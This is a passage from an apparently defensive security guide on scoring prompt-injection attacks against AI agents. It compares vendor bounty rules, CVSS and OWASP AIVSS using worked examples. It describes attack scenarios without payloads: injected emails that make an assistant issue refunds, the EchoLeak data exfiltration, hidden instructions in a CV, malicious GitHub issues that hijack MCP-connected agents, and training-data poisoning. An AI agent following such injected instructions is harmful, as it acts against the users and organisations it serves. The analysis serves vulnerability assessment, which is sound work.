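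A 50% threshold is also strict if the attacker can retry. With 20 independent attempts, an attack that works 3.4% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once. That rate is far too low to qualify for OpenAI's bounty, but a patient attacker might still find the attack usable. The threshold makes sense for deciding which reports a company will pay for, but missing it doesn't show that an attack is harmless.

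A second approach treats unreliability as high attack complexity, which is a CVSS metric. In version 3.1, complexity is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and so takes measurable effort to prepare or carry out. The model's random choices are outside the attacker's control, which is an argument for High, but sending the same email 20 times takes hardly any effort.

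It seems more sensible to ask why the attack fails. If it works only when a particular document happens to be in the agent's context, the attacker has to arrange that or wait for it, and High is reasonable. If it fails by chance and the attacker can retry freely, Low is better. Version 4.0 complicates the choice by moving race conditions and similar obstacles into a separate metric, Attack Requirements.

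The remaining option is to rate the worst case, as if the attack always worked. This fits Microsoft's practice for software updates. It also keeps the rating stable when a new model version lowers the success rate from 8% to 3%. The drawback is that an attack that worked once in 10,000 attempts would get the same rating as one that works reliably, so the security team would need another way to decide which to fix first.

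For a privileged action or data theft, the worst case is probably the best starting point for the severity rating if someone has reproduced the attack more than once. The measured success rate should appear beside the severity tier, along with the number of runs, the model version and the safeguards that were on. The security team can then sort attacks by success rate, and later testers can compare their results with it.

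### When another attempt costs nothing

A low success rate protects people mainly by making the attacker try again, so it matters most when trying again is hard. In the version of the refund attack that needs no action from staff, the stranger can send 20 emails as easily as one. If the assistant obeys 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 emails give the stranger about a 64% chance of at least one refund.

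Now suppose that the attack works only if an employee clicks a link in the email, which happens 10% of the time. The chance of success per email falls to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is only about 10%. Each failure is also riskier for the attacker, because an employee who sees the strange link may report it.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to send another message to try again, as with the stored lead in SalesBleed. If employees' ordinary work causes a company's assistant to retrieve a poisoned document every week, the attack has another chance to succeed each time.

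A failed attack can still expose the attacker if the agent reports it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of them. The ordinary model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, flagged 89.8% of the injections, but a version trained to resist prompt injection flagged only 54.6%. If an agent ignores an attack without reporting it, the user is protected that time, but the attacker can keep trying.

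Some attackers get only one chance. The job candidate who hides instructions in a CV may have only one application read by the recruiter's model, and can't submit it 20 times without someone noticing. In that case, an attack with a 5% success rate has about a 5% chance of working, even though nobody has to click anything.

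## Place the finding in a severity tier

Once an assessor knows whose authority an attack used, what the victim did and how often the attack works, they can use a vendor's published rules to place the finding in a severity tier. The result depends heavily on the vendor. If an employee approved the harmful action, Microsoft might rate the flaw Important while GitHub rejects the report.

Most AI vendors don't publish rules this specific. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors, generally companies that provide models, specified which AI issues they would accept. Another 44% didn't discuss AI at all, and 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. An assessor dealing with one of those vendors has to use another company's severity scheme.

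### Microsoft's row for prompt injection

Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the model's unintended output has "a specific security impact". The row in its bug bar lists three impacts:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf | None | Critical |
| The same | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
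| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Not considered | No tier |

The last line has the label "Content-related issue" instead of a tier. Microsoft assesses these issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI, so an assessor shouldn't rate them Moderate or Low. Researchers can report them as "AI derived harm" under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, but generally won't earn a reward.

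The row has no Moderate or Low entry, but the bounty programme offers $1,000 for Moderate findings in the category that includes prompt injection, so Microsoft evidently expects some findings in that category to rate below Important. A Moderate rating could come from the assessor's judgement or from Microsoft's older criteria for online services, which the programme also accepts. Microsoft calls the table a guideline and says it also considers "the ease of exploitation".

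It doesn't explain how far ease of exploitation can move a rating, or in which direction. A required click could be counted twice, once in the row and again because it makes the attack harder. It seems best to adjust only for obstacles that the row leaves out, such as the need for a particular document to be in the agent's context.

#### Choosing the right row

Some findings fit more than one row. Suppose an attacker gets a shared chatbot to reveal another customer's question about a medical claim. If an assessor treats this as prompt injection that needed no user interaction, the finding is Critical. But Microsoft also has a row for "input extraction", in which a crafted input makes the model reveal another user's input. Under that row, the finding is Important if the revealed input is confidential and Low if it is general or public, regardless of user interaction.

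Microsoft puts input extraction in a category for information that an attacker infers by using the model. Input extraction seems the better fit when the attacker asks the chatbot for the information in their own session. Prompt injection fits better when the attacker plants text that makes the victim's agent send data out, as in EchoLeak.

Microsoft says that its list may be incomplete, that it will classify anything missing at its own discretion, and that it may change the classifications at any time. An assessor who uses the table should therefore record the date of their copy.

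### What Microsoft changed after 2023

In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft used the term "command injection" rather than "prompt injection", partly to cover instructions that aren't text, such as those in a specially crafted image.

The rating then depended on who saw or was affected by the manipulated response. The announcement has no test for user interaction, and the shop loses the same money in all four versions of the refund attack, so they would probably have received the same rating.

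The current row includes the number of clicks as a criterion, but no longer includes who relies on the output. The job candidate's CV with hidden instructions qualified for higher severity under the 2023 criteria. It has no tier under the current row because the candidate steals no data and only changes what the model writes.

An assessor could still rate the finding Critical if the recruiter's system automatically invites approved candidates to interview. The invitation would arguably be a privileged action, and the recruiter would have done nothing to trigger it. Two recruiting systems with the same weakness could therefore get very different severity ratings, depending on whether a person or a program reads the model's assessment.

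Microsoft kept the 2023 test for model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. Poisoning is Critical if the product uses the model for decisions that affect other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker. If a candidate corrupted the recruiter's training data to favour their own CV, the finding would be Critical, but if they got the same false assessment with hidden text, it would be an unrated content issue.

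The hidden text should have a severity tier, though arguably a lower one than poisoning, which can distort a model's answers for many people until someone retrains it.

### Google's rewards by outcome

Google first considers what happened to the victim. In its earlier criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted attacks on training data only when the model's output changed "the state of a victim's account or data". It rejected incorrect output that could not feasibly harm Google or its users.

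Google now has a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced on 6 October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives these maximum rewards:

| Outcome | Flagship products | Standard products | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack changes the victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | Not given |
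| Attack exfiltrates sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Google ranks harmful actions above data theft in its flagship products, which include the Gemini apps, the AI features in Google Search and the core Workspace applications. In standard products, which include AI Studio and Jules, the maximums for the two are equal.

#### Which prompt injections qualify

According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, two of Google's own examples of qualifying bugs are prompt injections. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injected prompt summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek, however, reports that prompt injections are outside the programme's scope, along with jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to break its own content rules). Taken literally, that would exclude both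 examples and nearly every other attack discussed here.

The two accounts are consistent if Google excludes injections that affect only what the model writes. SecurityWeek quotes Google explaining the exclusion by saying that a reward programme isn't the right format for "content-related issues", which supports this reading. Microsoft uses the same phrase for the line without a tier.

#### User approval and clicks

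SecurityWeek describes the qualifying leaks as those that happen "without user approval". It doesn't list that condition for attacks that change an account or data, and it lists no lower maximum for attacks that need a click. Google's reward panel may still consider clicks when it decides how much to pay, but the victim's actions don't determine which maximum applies.

Google does distinguish zero-click attacks in its Android programme. SecurityWeek reports that a later revision raised the maximum reward for a zero-click attack that gains lasting access to the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. That revision covered other Google programmes but did not change the AI rewards.

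### 0DIN's four dimensions

In 0DIN's scheme, how much the victim has to do is one of four factors that affect the reward. Eddings lists them as the type of violation, its impact, its delivery (rated from High for zero-click to Low for active deception), and how many products it affects.

The reward range depends on the type of violation. The table combines the ranges in 0DIN's *Program Scope* with some of Eddings's examples of impact.

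| Violation | Reward | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read: the agent discloses data | $1,000–5,000 | Credentials or a full database | Internal documentation |
| Write: the agent changes data | $2,500–7,500 | A persistent backdoor | Temporary changes to private data |
| Execute: the agent runs a command or takes an action | $5,000–15,000 | Arbitrary commands | Limited commands on private resources |

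0DIN generally values actions above data theft, as Google does in its flagship products. But the ranges overlap, so the worst data leak can earn as much as the mildest execute violation, such as a minor change to someone's data.

*The Rise of Agentic App Violations* (Hall, 2026) counts a payment, an email or a deployment as an execute violation if an attacker shouldn't have been able to trigger it. The refund attack therefore falls in the highest range, even though a payment isn't an obvious match for any of the violation types.

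Its impact grade is less clear. Eddings's examples of execute violations all involve computer commands, and none involves money. One small refund would presumably be Low, while a method of draining the shop's account would deserve a higher grade. Eddings also requires every qualifying report to involve private data, and an unauthorised payment may not meet that requirement.

0DIN doesn't publish a formula for combining the four dimensions. Eddings describes only the extremes, placing a zero-click attack that runs code on several platforms at the top and a low-impact leak that depends on deception near the bottom. Between those extremes, two assessors could agree on all four grades and still disagree about the reward, a weakness similar to DREAD's.

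### Rules that decide only whether a report qualifies

OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic don't set a separate severity level for injections that need a click. Their published rules mainly cover which reports they accept, and the victim's role in the attack can affect whether they accept a report.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't distinguish between hijacking attacks that need a click and those that don't. Its 50% reproduction threshold seems to apply to the agent's behaviour once it has the attacker's text. If so, the threshold doesn't require half of all employees to click the link.

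OpenAI's safety programme also accepts some findings that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities if they pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm, but jailbreaks remain out of scope. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other if a researcher submits to the wrong programme.

#### GitHub

GitHub's rules for its coding assistant, Copilot, exclude reports that show only that untrusted text influenced the output. An injection may qualify if it has a concrete effect, such as exposing another repository's data, gaining extra privileges, or taking an action "without required user confirmation". If the user reviewed and accepted a change, GitHub treats the result as the user's decision.

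If an assistant never asks before paying a refund, an attack on it can't meet the condition about confirmation, because there is no required confirmation to bypass. A researcher would have to argue instead that the stranger gained the employee's privileges, even though an assistant with no confirmation step is more dangerous than one that has it.

GitHub's *Raising the bar* explains the reasoning behind these rules. If an attack requires the victim to "actively seek out and engage with" the attacker's material, GitHub treats the victim's decision to trust that material as the security boundary. Its examples include cloning a malicious repository and asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code. This reasoning makes sense for someone who downloads a stranger's program, but less sense for incoming email, which employees don't seek out and can't judge before reading.

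GitHub applies a related rule to Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in a repository. GitHub considers it normal for an issue's text to steer the agent within that repository. A report qualifies if the agent reaches beyond its assigned repository to another repository, a secret or a network resource, or if its changes skip a required review. Under this rule, the malicious issue title in the Cline compromise would not qualify on its own. The attack would qualify only once the attacker could reach the publishing credentials.

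GitHub has the strictest rule, which applies to its MCP server. The server lets outside AI clients use GitHub with the user's credentials, and GitHub accepts a report only if the server returns data or performs an action that those credentials don't allow. A confused deputy attack never needs to exceed those permissions, because it uses access the victim already has.

Eddings takes almost the opposite view. 0DIN's example of a top submission is an injection in a GitHub issue that makes coding agents connected through MCP leak a repository's secrets. Eddings also lists a real 2025 case in which malicious issues hijacked agents through GitHub's own MCP integration and exposed private repositories.

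GitHub's position is defensible, since it receives a valid request and can't tell what text prompted it. The maker of the client is better placed to fix the problem. But a researcher who reports such an attack only to GitHub may conclude that it isn't serious, when GitHub has just decided that the flaw is in someone else's software.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's bounty policy, published in May 2026, doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It excludes problems with the model's content and responses, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, which should be reported to a separate address. An injection that makes a product take an unauthorised action might count as a product flaw, but the policy doesn't settle this.

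The policy also excludes "social engineering (including phishing attempts)", which could rule out an attack that starts when the victim clicks a stranger's link. The exclusion probably covers more than researchers tricking Anthropic's staff, because a separate rule already forbids that.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic's documentation states that users are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. Under the bounty policy, users who turn on the mode that automatically accepts file edits are likewise responsible for the consequences. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt, but as of May it was working on a general fix and expected to close many of these reports as duplicates.

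### Bugcrowd's changing baseline

Bugcrowd runs bug bounty programmes for other companies and publishes a taxonomy that gives each kind of flaw a starting priority, from P1 (most severe) to P5. In March 2025, it gave prompt injection a flat P1, the same as SQL injection, and listed "Excessive Agency/Permission Manipulation" separately as P2 (Bugcrowd, 2025). An assessor could have put the refund attack in either category, and the number of clicks it needed wouldn't have changed the priority.

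Version 1.17 of the taxonomy, from August 2025, is more specific. Docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, the documentation for a software library that includes the taxonomy, lists only one entry under prompt injection, a P2 for leaking the system prompt, which Microsoft doesn't consider a vulnerability. Other AI entries are rated by what the attacker gets. For example, leaking personal data between customers and compromising a whole system are both P1. None of the AI ratings depends on user interaction, and no AI entry clearly covers an unauthorised refund.

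Bugcrowd does seem to consider clicks when rating some older web flaws. In the March 2025 version, stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves malicious code on a site for later visitors, could be P2. Reflected cross-site scripting, which usually requires the victim to follow a link, was P3. That difference closely resembles the one between Microsoft's two tiers.

According to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026), version 1.18, released in March 2026, can suggest CVSS values to customers who opt in. CVSS includes a user interaction metric, so those customers' AI ratings may distinguish zero-click attacks from click-required ones, which the P1 to P5 priorities do not.

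### The refund assistant under seven schemes

The table applies these rules to the four versions of the refund attack. It assumes that every scheme covers the assistant, that the assistant is a flagship product under Google's scheme, and that the attack meets OpenAI's reproduction threshold.

| Scheme | A: nobody acts | B: employee asks for a summary | C: employee clicks a link | D: employee presses Approve |
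|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | Probably Critical | Important | Important |
| Google | Up to $20,000 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $20,000 | Unclear |
| 0DIN | Execute, delivery High | Execute, delivery Medium or High | Execute, delivery Low | Execute, delivery Low |
| OpenAI | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Unclear |
| GitHub | Possibly eligible | Unclear | Unclear | Ineligible |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly ineligible | Probably ineligible |
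| Bugcrowd 1.17 | No clear entry | No clear entry | No clear entry | No clear entry |

For Version B, Critical seems more likely than Important, though this is the least certain of the Microsoft ratings. EchoLeak also needed a question from the employee, and Microsoft scored that attack as requiring no user interaction. The case for Important is that typing a request is "some user interaction" in the ordinary sense.

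Version D could be rated Important and still earn no reward. Microsoft excludes findings that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" from its Copilot bounty. It doesn't define the phrase there, but its Windows criteria classify clicking through a decision dialog as extensive. If the same definition applies, pressing Approve might disqualify the report.

It is unclear whether version D qualifies with Google, because the user-approval condition appears only in SecurityWeek's description of data leaks, and a refund changes an account rather than leaking data. If the attack had stolen customer records after the employee approved the transfer, the finding would probably not qualify.

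### How much depends on the click

The uncertainty over version B has very different consequences in the three main schemes. At Microsoft, it decides the tier, and in the Copilot bounty it would also decide whether the maximum reward for an injection is $8,000 or $4,000. At 0DIN, it changes one grade out of four. At Google, it doesn't affect the maximum reward.

Microsoft's approach therefore gives researchers a strong incentive to eliminate the need for any click in an attack, as Aim's researchers did with EchoLeak. This can be useful because the vendor learns how severe the flaw is before an attacker does. It also gives researchers and vendors good reason to argue over whether a routine question counts as interaction.

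The schemes also differ in how they compare minor and serious losses. Suppose two attacks affect a flagship product. One deletes a meeting from the victim's calendar without the victim doing anything, and the other copies all the victim's email after one click on a stranger's link.

| Scheme | Meeting deleted, no click | All email copied, one click |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | Important |
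| Google | Up to $20,000 | Up to $15,000 |
| 0DIN | Write, low impact, delivery High: $2,500–7,500 | Read, medium or high impact, delivery Low: $1,000–5,000 |

Microsoft puts the deleted meeting in a higher tier than the email theft because nobody clicked, and Google gives it a higher maximum reward because it is an action. 0DIN's reward range is also higher for the deleted meeting, but the two ranges overlap, so the email theft could earn more. Nassi and colleagues rated the email theft the greater risk, and most people would also rather lose a meeting than have their email stolen.

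Google's figures are maximums, so its panel could pay very little for a deleted meeting. Microsoft could also use its discretion to lower the rating. But an assessor who follows the published categories mechanically will rank the deleted meeting first. A company that adopts Microsoft's tiers for its own queue could avoid this by also recording an impact grade like 0DIN's for each finding, and allowing a high-impact Important finding to rank above a low-impact Critical one.

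## Score the finding with CVSS

Microsoft's severity tiers rank an attack that deletes a meeting without a click above one that steals a mailbox's contents but needs a click. CVSS can reverse that order because it scores the victim's loss and the ease of the attack separately, then adds the two scores.

### The base formula

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines eight choices. Four describe how easy the attack is, and FIRST gives each possible answer a number:

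| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (the last two rise to 0.68 and 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

Multiplying them gives the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

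An attacker who only has to send an email works over a network, needs no privileges, and usually faces low complexity. The result depends on the victim's part:

- With no interaction, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest value the formula allows.
- With interaction required, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84.

Three more choices describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each is High (0.56), Low (0.22) or None (0), and they combine into an impact sub-score (ISS):

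ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The eighth choice, Scope (S), records whether the harm reaches something controlled by a different security authority from the flawed component. A security authority is whatever decides who may access what, such as an application or an operating system. The impact is then:

- Scope Unchanged: 6.42 × ISS
- Scope Changed: 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

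The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, capped at 10, and rounded up to one decimal place. The score is 0 if the impact is 0.

Suppose deleting the meeting is a Low loss of integrity and stealing the mailbox is a High loss of confidentiality, with Scope Unchanged in both. The deletion scores 5.3 (1.41 + 3.89) and the theft scores 6.5 (3.60 + 2.84, rounded up). The theft therefore ranks higher, even though it needed a click.

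The constants in the CVSS formula don't measure how people behave. For example, requiring user interaction cuts the exploitability score by 27%, but if only 10% of users clicked, there would be 90% fewer victims. FIRST's working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity groups, and worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those groups. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, notes that the group had to rely on expert opinion because no ground truth was available.

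FIRST also accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination that its experts considered High can score from 6.6 to 9.3.

### EchoLeak, step by step

A CVSS vector records the eight choices in compact form, with UI:N, for example, meaning no user interaction. In the vector that GCVE reproduces for EchoLeak, Microsoft chose Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, None for both Privileges Required and User Interaction, and Changed for Scope. It rated the loss of confidentiality High, the loss of integrity Low and the loss of availability None. The score follows in five steps:

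1. Exploitability is 3.887, as calculated above.
2. The impact sub-score is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568.
3. With Scope Changed, the impact is 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.717.
4. The total is 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29.
5. Rounding up gives 9.3, which is Critical.

Changing only User Interaction to Required lowers exploitability to 2.835. The total becomes 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2. The severity rating drops from Critical to High, and Microsoft's tier would similarly drop from Critical to Important.

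The change of label isn't decisive, because both scores lie within the range that FIRST allows for a combination its experts meant to call High. The formula isn't precise enough to determine whether EchoLeak deserved to be called Critical.

Microsoft's full vector also includes three temporal metrics, which adjust the score for circumstances that change over time. It recorded that no exploit was proven (0.91), that an official fix existed (0.95) and that the flaw was confirmed (1):

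9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, rounded up to 8.1

EchoLeak's temporal score is only High, although the attack needs no user interaction. An assessor comparing two findings should check that both scores are base scores. Otherwise, a patched zero-click flaw may appear less severe than an unpatched one that needs a click.

### Why EchoLeak also scored 7.5

NVD agreed with Microsoft that EchoLeak needed no user interaction, but it entered Scope as Unchanged and integrity as None. Those values give an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and adding 3.89 for exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The table shows how each difference affects the score separately, and how requiring a click would change the score in each case.

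| Scope and integrity | No interaction | Interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, Low (Microsoft) | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Changed, None | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Unchanged, Low | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Unchanged, None (NVD) | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Requiring a click lowers the score by 1.0 to 1.2 points. NVD's two changes lower it by 1.8. Changing either Scope or User Interaction alone lowers EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 8.2.

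NVD doesn't explain its choices in the record, but its notes on another flaw suggest a reason. For CVE-2025-21416, NVD also replaced a Changed scope with Unchanged, noting "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." Microsoft's public description of EchoLeak is a single sentence about disclosing information over a network, so an analyst relying on it would find no mention of a boundary or of altered data.

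Aim's technical account gives better grounds for Microsoft's choice of scope. The flaw was in Copilot, but the data came from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. FIRST treats a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it, and people also use their mailboxes without Copilot. One could argue instead that Microsoft 365 controls access to all of them, so they share one authority. The Low integrity value is harder to judge. It may refer to the attacker's influence on Copilot's answer, though Microsoft doesn't say.

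Counting the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction therefore changes the score by about one point, while the less publicised disagreement over scope and integrity changes it by nearly two. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so readers can at least see where two scorers differ.

### The refund assistant's score

An unauthorised refund is mainly a loss of integrity, since the stranger changes the shop's accounts without reading anything. FIRST allows a High integrity rating when an attacker can modify only some data but the change has a direct, serious consequence. For a small refund with little effect, Low is more reasonable.

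If the stranger can also make the assistant disclose all the customer records, confidentiality is High as well. The impact sub-score is then 1 − (0.44 × 0.44) = 0.8064, and the impact is 5.18. Adding 3.89 gives 9.06, and adding 2.84 gives 8.01. The table assumes Scope is Unchanged.

| What the stranger achieves | Version A: nobody acts | Versions B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Refund with serious consequences | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |
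| Refund with minor consequences | 5.3, Medium | 4.3, Medium |
| Serious refund and customer records | 9.1, Critical | 8.1, High |

Requiring user interaction lowers the score by one point in every row, because CVSS adds exploitability to impact. In the earlier calculation of expected victims, requiring a click divided the total harm instead, so it prevented more harm when the potential harm was greater.

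Because CVSS caps scores at 10, user interaction has less effect on the scores of the worst attacks. An attack that crosses scopes and causes a High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 10.0 without interaction and 9.6 with it. Both scores are Critical, the top rating, so a vendor using CVSS could rate an attack Critical even if it needs a click. The same attack would be Important under Microsoft's prompt-injection row.

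### None, Passive and Active in version 4.0

CVSS 3.1 gives versions B, C and D the same score, but CVSS 4.0 distinguishes B, where user interaction is Passive, from C and D, where it is Active. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also replaces Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and any subsequent systems.

CVSS 4.0 also calculates scores differently. Debian's *cvss4.py*, a Python version of Red Hat's calculator, sorts findings into groups, looks up a score for each group and adjusts it for the finding's position within the group. The most exploitable group contains only network attacks that need neither privileges nor interaction. An otherwise identical attack that needs Passive or Active interaction falls into the next group, where the choice between the two changes the score only slightly.

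The following vector describes an attack that takes complete control of one system and affects no others, with the value for User Interaction left blank:

CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:_/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

AT stands for Attack Requirements. A V before C, I or A marks the vulnerable system, and an S marks the subsequent system. The table lists three scores for this vector and three for a refund whose only impact is a High loss of integrity.

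| Attack | None | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control of one system | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Refund with serious consequences | 8.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Nearly all the reduction in score comes from the change from None to Passive. For the refund, requiring an employee to request a summary lowers the score by 1.6 points, and requiring a click on a stranger's link instead lowers it by only another 0.2. Because of this difference, the new values leave most of the dispute over EchoLeak unresolved, though they describe the victim's part more accurately.

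The reduction is also larger than in version 3.1, at least for the refund, and this affects how the deleted meeting compares with the stolen mailbox. They scored 5.3 and 6.5 under version 3.1, but both score 6.9 under version 4.0. An assessor who thinks the stolen mailbox is clearly worse will have to show that some other way.

### What CVSS leaves out

CVSS has no metric for how many tools an agent can use. An assistant that can search one mailbox and one that can search a company's entire file store may both have High confidentiality impact. FIRST tells assessors to score the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, so extra tools affect the score only if they make that outcome worse.

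CVSS also has no metric for financial loss. FIRST lists monetary losses and the number of customers among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. A stranger might be able to obtain one $20 refund or empty the shop's account, and this difference affects the score only through the choice between Low and High integrity impact.

A company can correct for some of this with CVSS's environmental metrics, which adapt a score to one organisation. If a loss of integrity would be catastrophic for the shop, the shop can set its Integrity Requirement to High, which multiplies the integrity value by 1.5. The CVSS 3.1 score for version A of the refund then rises from 7.5 to 9.3. With a Low requirement, it falls to 5.7. These adjustments help the shop prioritise its own repairs, but they don't change the vendor's public base score.

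Unreliability is harder to express because Attack Complexity has only two values. An attack that works in 5% of runs may get the same value as one that works in 95%. If an assessor chose High complexity to account for failed runs, that change alone would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5, a bigger drop than a required click would cause.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) reports a related problem with using CVSS 3.1 to assess risks in systems built on language models. Version 3.1 cannot natively represent repeated loops between agents and tools, so the assessors had to approximate them with the four exploitability metrics. Different families of attack received similar values, which made them harder to rank. Similarly, EchoLeak and version A of the refund both have the maximum exploitability of 3.89, although EchoLeak had to get past several filters and the refund attack only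 needs the assistant to follow the injected instructions.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) compared CVSS 4.0 scores with a language model judge's verdicts on skills, the add-ons that give agents new instructions and abilities. It also scored each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of its own. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84, but the judge still rated them suspicious because their instructions created ways for data to leave. For prompt injection, the mean was 3.57, also in the Low band. This is reasonable evidence that the two methods capture different things, but it doesn't establish that the judge's verdicts were correct, since a language model's verdict isn't an independent measure of harm.

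### OWASP's score for agents

The most developed proposal is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026) announced the current draft on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In the middle of the year, the security vendor Spektion still described AIVSS as early-stage at version 0.8.

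The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context and unpredictability
- opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification

The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to fill:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

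The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones that the assessor can show to work.

For version A of the refund assistant, a plausible assessment gives 1 each for autonomy, natural language and unpredictability, and 0.5 each for tools, context, opacity and memory, for a total of 5. With weak safeguards, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63, which raises the score from 8.7 to 9.3.

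With the same factors, version C rises from 6.9 to 8.4. The click lowered the score by 1.8 points in CVSS 4.0 but lowers it by only 0.9 here, because findings that start lower gain more. In version D, an employee must approve the payment, so autonomy drops to 0 and the score is 8.1. That score counts the approval twice, as Active interaction and as reduced autonomy.

#### Problems with the proposal

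OWASP applies the method to ten invented scenarios. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. With every example in the top two bands, the scale doesn't help much in deciding what to fix first, although OWASP presumably chose serious risks as examples.

The lowest of the ten also seems to contain a scoring mistake. In it, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP sets user interaction to Active because the attacker must take part in the dialogue, but this CVSS metric counts only participation by people other than the attacker. Correcting the value to None raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. If the designers of a scoring system can make this mistake, busy assessors probably will too.

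OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within one band, and it describes the 0.67 floor as provisional. That factor needs particular care because strong safeguards would lower version A's score from 9.3 to 6.3, a much larger change than any of the user's actions produces.

An agent's unpredictability can lower a CVSS score, by making Attack Complexity High, but it raises an AIVSS score. Both can be reasonable, because unpredictability makes an attack less reliable, and so harder to use, but also makes the agent harder to secure. Neither calculation includes the measured attack success rate.

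The ten factors are probably more useful than the total. OWASP advises that when the uplift far exceeds the original CVSS score, the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much. For example, the shop could limit how much the refund assistant can pay, which would reduce the loss whether or not an employee clicked.

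## Check the rating against published Copilot vulnerabilities

After placing a finding in a tier and scoring it, an assessor can compare the result with Microsoft's ratings of similar vulnerabilities. When Microsoft publishes a CVE for Copilot, it includes a severity tier and a CVSS vector, which records whether Microsoft judged that the attack needs user interaction. Under Microsoft's AI bug bar, attacks that need no interaction should be Critical and attacks that need some should be Important, but Microsoft has also rated most of the published attacks that need interaction Critical.

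### Thirteen records

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which rates reports, publishes a file for each vulnerability, and these files are the best evidence. One example is MSRC's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. GCVE keeps copies of some of these files, such as *MSRC_CVE-2026-26136* (2026). For a few vulnerabilities, the tier comes from the security company STAR Labs' pages, such as *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), which show Microsoft's tier beside a CVSS score.

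The table covers thirteen Copilot vulnerabilities that Microsoft describes as some form of injection. Microsoft labels most of them "command injection", the term it used for prompt injection in 2023. The public descriptions are only a sentence long, so a few of these flaws may not involve a model following a stranger's text. Microsoft assigned the interaction values and scores under CVSS 3.1.

| CVE | Published | User interaction | Score | Tier | Fits the rule? | Source |
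|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | October 2025 | None | 9.3 | Critical | Yes | GCVE, STAR Labs |
| CVE-2025-59272 | October 2025 | None | 9.3 | Critical | Yes | GCVE |
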